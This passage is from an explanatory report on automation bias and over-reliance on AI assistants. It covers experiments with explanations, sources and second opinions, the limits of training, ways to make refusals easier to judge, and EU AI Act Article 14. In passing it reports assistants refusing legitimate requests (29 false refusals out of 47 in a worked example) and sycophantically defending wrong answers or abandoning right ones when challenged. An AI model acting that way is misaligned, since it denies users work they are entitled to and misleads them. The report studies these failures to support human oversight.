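On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by about 5% when the system was wrong. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy to judge, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the obvious mistakes taught people to rely on the system less. An explanation is more likely to help a reader who could have recognised the mistake without it.

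Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the alternative answer whenever the system was unsure. This made people agree with doubtful answers less often, but did not measurably raise their accuracy.

Sources give people a place to check an assistant's answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional assistant. Its replies varied in whether they were correct, whether they included an explanation, and whether they linked to three web pages. The table shows how often participants' answers matched the assistant's.

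| Reply | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The gap is negative in the first row because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong on their own, so a wrong answer often matched what participants already believed. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a remedy should. But adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers again, by almost nine points.

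Participants opened a source in only about a quarter of cases. On average, they spent half a minute longer on a wrong answer when it came with sources. If all the extra time was spent in the cases where they opened a source, each check took just under two minutes. That is a short time to spend checking a legal citation or a drug dose, but hardly anyone would spend it on every sentence.

Sources also raised participants' confidence when the assistant was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Some of that confidence was justified, because some people had used the links to correct the answer. But 68% still agreed with the wrong answer, so the links probably reassured some people who never opened them. The pages in this experiment were real and relevant, but links to invented or unrelated pages would equally reassure people who don't click.

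Participants also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one reply included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and one could be hard to notice in a longer or more technical reply.

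### Checking outside the conversation

Challenging an assistant within the chat is a poor check, because the assistant may defend a wrong answer or abandon a right one. According to Walsh, the researchers who studied the Boston Consulting Group consultants recommend checking facts outside the chat and running separate "judge agents", AI systems that criticise other systems' output. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests starting with a neutral prompt that doesn't reveal the user's opinion, and consulting outside sources for important decisions. It describes these suggestions as "hypothesis-generating", and the consultants' study did not test the researchers' advice either.

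How much a second model helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82 questions and are both wrong on one of those, so the error rate when they agree is about 1%, compared with 10% for one model alone. If the second model shares half of the first one's errors, they agree on 90 questions and are both wrong on five, an error rate of about 6%. In both cases, each model is wrong on half of the questions where they disagree, so the user still has to find out which model is right.

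*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested whether second opinions help people judge an AI model's recommendations. In two experiments with 944 participants in total, people judged whether film reviews were positive, with a recommendation from the model. Some also saw a second opinion on every review. Those who did accepted fewer wrong recommendations but rejected more right ones, and their accuracy did not measurably improve. Whether the researchers said the second opinion came from a person or from another AI model made no difference.

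One reason was that the second opinion often disagreed when the first recommendation was right. In a third experiment, 336 people could choose whether to get a second opinion. Those who did over-relied less without rejecting more correct advice, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI model. People who ask may also be better judges to begin with. A reviewer that objects too often seems to cause the same problem as an alarm that goes off too often.

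These participants were judging film reviews and couldn't question either adviser. The closest test of a professional tool used Qazi and colleagues' traffic light, which shows other models' confidence but not their reasons. Neither experiment tested whether professionals make better decisions when they take a disputed answer to a fresh conversation or a different assistant. Kim and colleagues' results give more support to opening a reliable source, which can also settle a disagreement between two models.

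### What general training leaves out

A course can teach people that assistants make mistakes and what kinds to expect, but not which particular answer is wrong, and people may need the training months after they took it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 20 hours of instruction did not enable physicians to make up for faulty advice. In the traffic-light trial, both groups had at least 10 hours of training, including practice in evaluating a model's output. The cues still improved scores, so help at the moment of decision evidently added to what training had achieved.

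Buçinca and colleagues cite similar findings from medical research, in which interruptions during a diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about their biases. But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from a language model when they also receive AI training or have a workflow designed for collaboration.

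The researchers who studied consultants also want companies to train staff to recognise persuasive tactics. This training is untested and could backfire. Honest corrections also contain apologies and extra data, so employees who learn to distrust both may reject good replies along with bad ones. A course should therefore include examples of assistants that were right to keep their position, and test whether employees can tell good replies from bad ones.

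### Making refusals easier to judge

A person facing a refusal needs to know whether to accept it, change the request or contest it. The assistant could help by giving its reason for refusing, saying what would change its answer, and naming a person to ask. Researchers have tested how giving reasons affects satisfaction, but not whether it helps people accept warranted refusals and contest mistaken ones. All three suggestions therefore rest on reasoning rather than experiments.

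Users who are told the real reason for a refusal know what to check. Where software enforces a written rule, the assistant could quote it. An assistant that withholds only part of an answer should say what it left out.

The second addition distinguishes refusals the user can resolve from final ones. For example, an assistant that can't open a spreadsheet might say it can work with pasted text. Stating a condition is riskier when the refusal is based on a rule. If the assistant says it gives information about certain doses only to pharmacists, anyone can claim to be one, so the condition should be something another person or system can confirm, such as a professional login.

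Appealing a refusal to a human reviewer helps when the user has evidence that the assistant can't verify. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, the assistant made 47 refusals, of which 29 were false, and users contested 20 of the false ones and 6 of the warranted ones. If a reviewer spends 10 minutes on each appeal and always decides correctly, the 26 appeals take 260 minutes and reverse 20 false refusals, or 13 minutes per reversal. Reviewing the other 21 refusals would take another 210 minutes and reverse nine more, at about 23 minutes each. Appeals take less time per reversal because users already know something about which refusals are wrong, but they don't help people who accept a false refusal without complaint.

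A reviewer should also record which rule caused each refusal that was overturned on appeal. If most involve the same rule, changing it would save more time than reviewing the mistaken refusals one by one.

The EU's Digital Services Act offers a legal model for explaining and reviewing refusals. It requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove a user's post, and to provide a complaints procedure in which staff supervise the decisions. Those duties cover published content, so they don't give an employee a right to appeal when an assistant declines a request.

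Researchers could test the three additions by adding them at random to warranted and false refusals and recording which refusals people contest. If a clear reason made people accept both kinds of refusal more readily, it would raise satisfaction without improving their judgement.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act names automation bias in Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems. These include systems for screening job applicants or assessing people's credit, and some systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The article would usually apply to an assistant that ranks job applicants, but not to one that a lawyer uses to draft letters.

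Most of Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name. Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and either build in suitable measures or specify measures for the customer to adopt. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

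Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use the system, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match independently before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

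An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The main weakness of the provision on automation bias is that awareness is hard to measure. An inspector can confirm that a manual or screen contains a warning, but not that the warning changes anyone's behavior. In Skitka's experiments, telling people that they must verify an aid's instructions had no reliable effect on their errors, so a provider might meet the duty with a warning that doesn't help the people who read it. The duty also falls on the provider, while over-reliance often results from decisions the deployer makes, such as how many cases an employee must review in a day.

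In the provision's defence, awareness is only one of several items it lists, and knowing about bias won't help a person who can't override the system. A law prescribing one design would also be premature, because forcing designs and second opinions have had mixed results.

Regulators could measure behaviour instead. A deployer could plant known errors among the recommendations its staff review, remove them before anyone acts on them, and report how often staff catch them. It would also have to report how often staff reject correct recommendations, or employees could score well by rejecting everything. An employee who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 60%, give or take about 21 points, so the figures would be meaningful only for a whole team. Article 14 doesn't require such a test, but the technical standards supporting the Act could include one.
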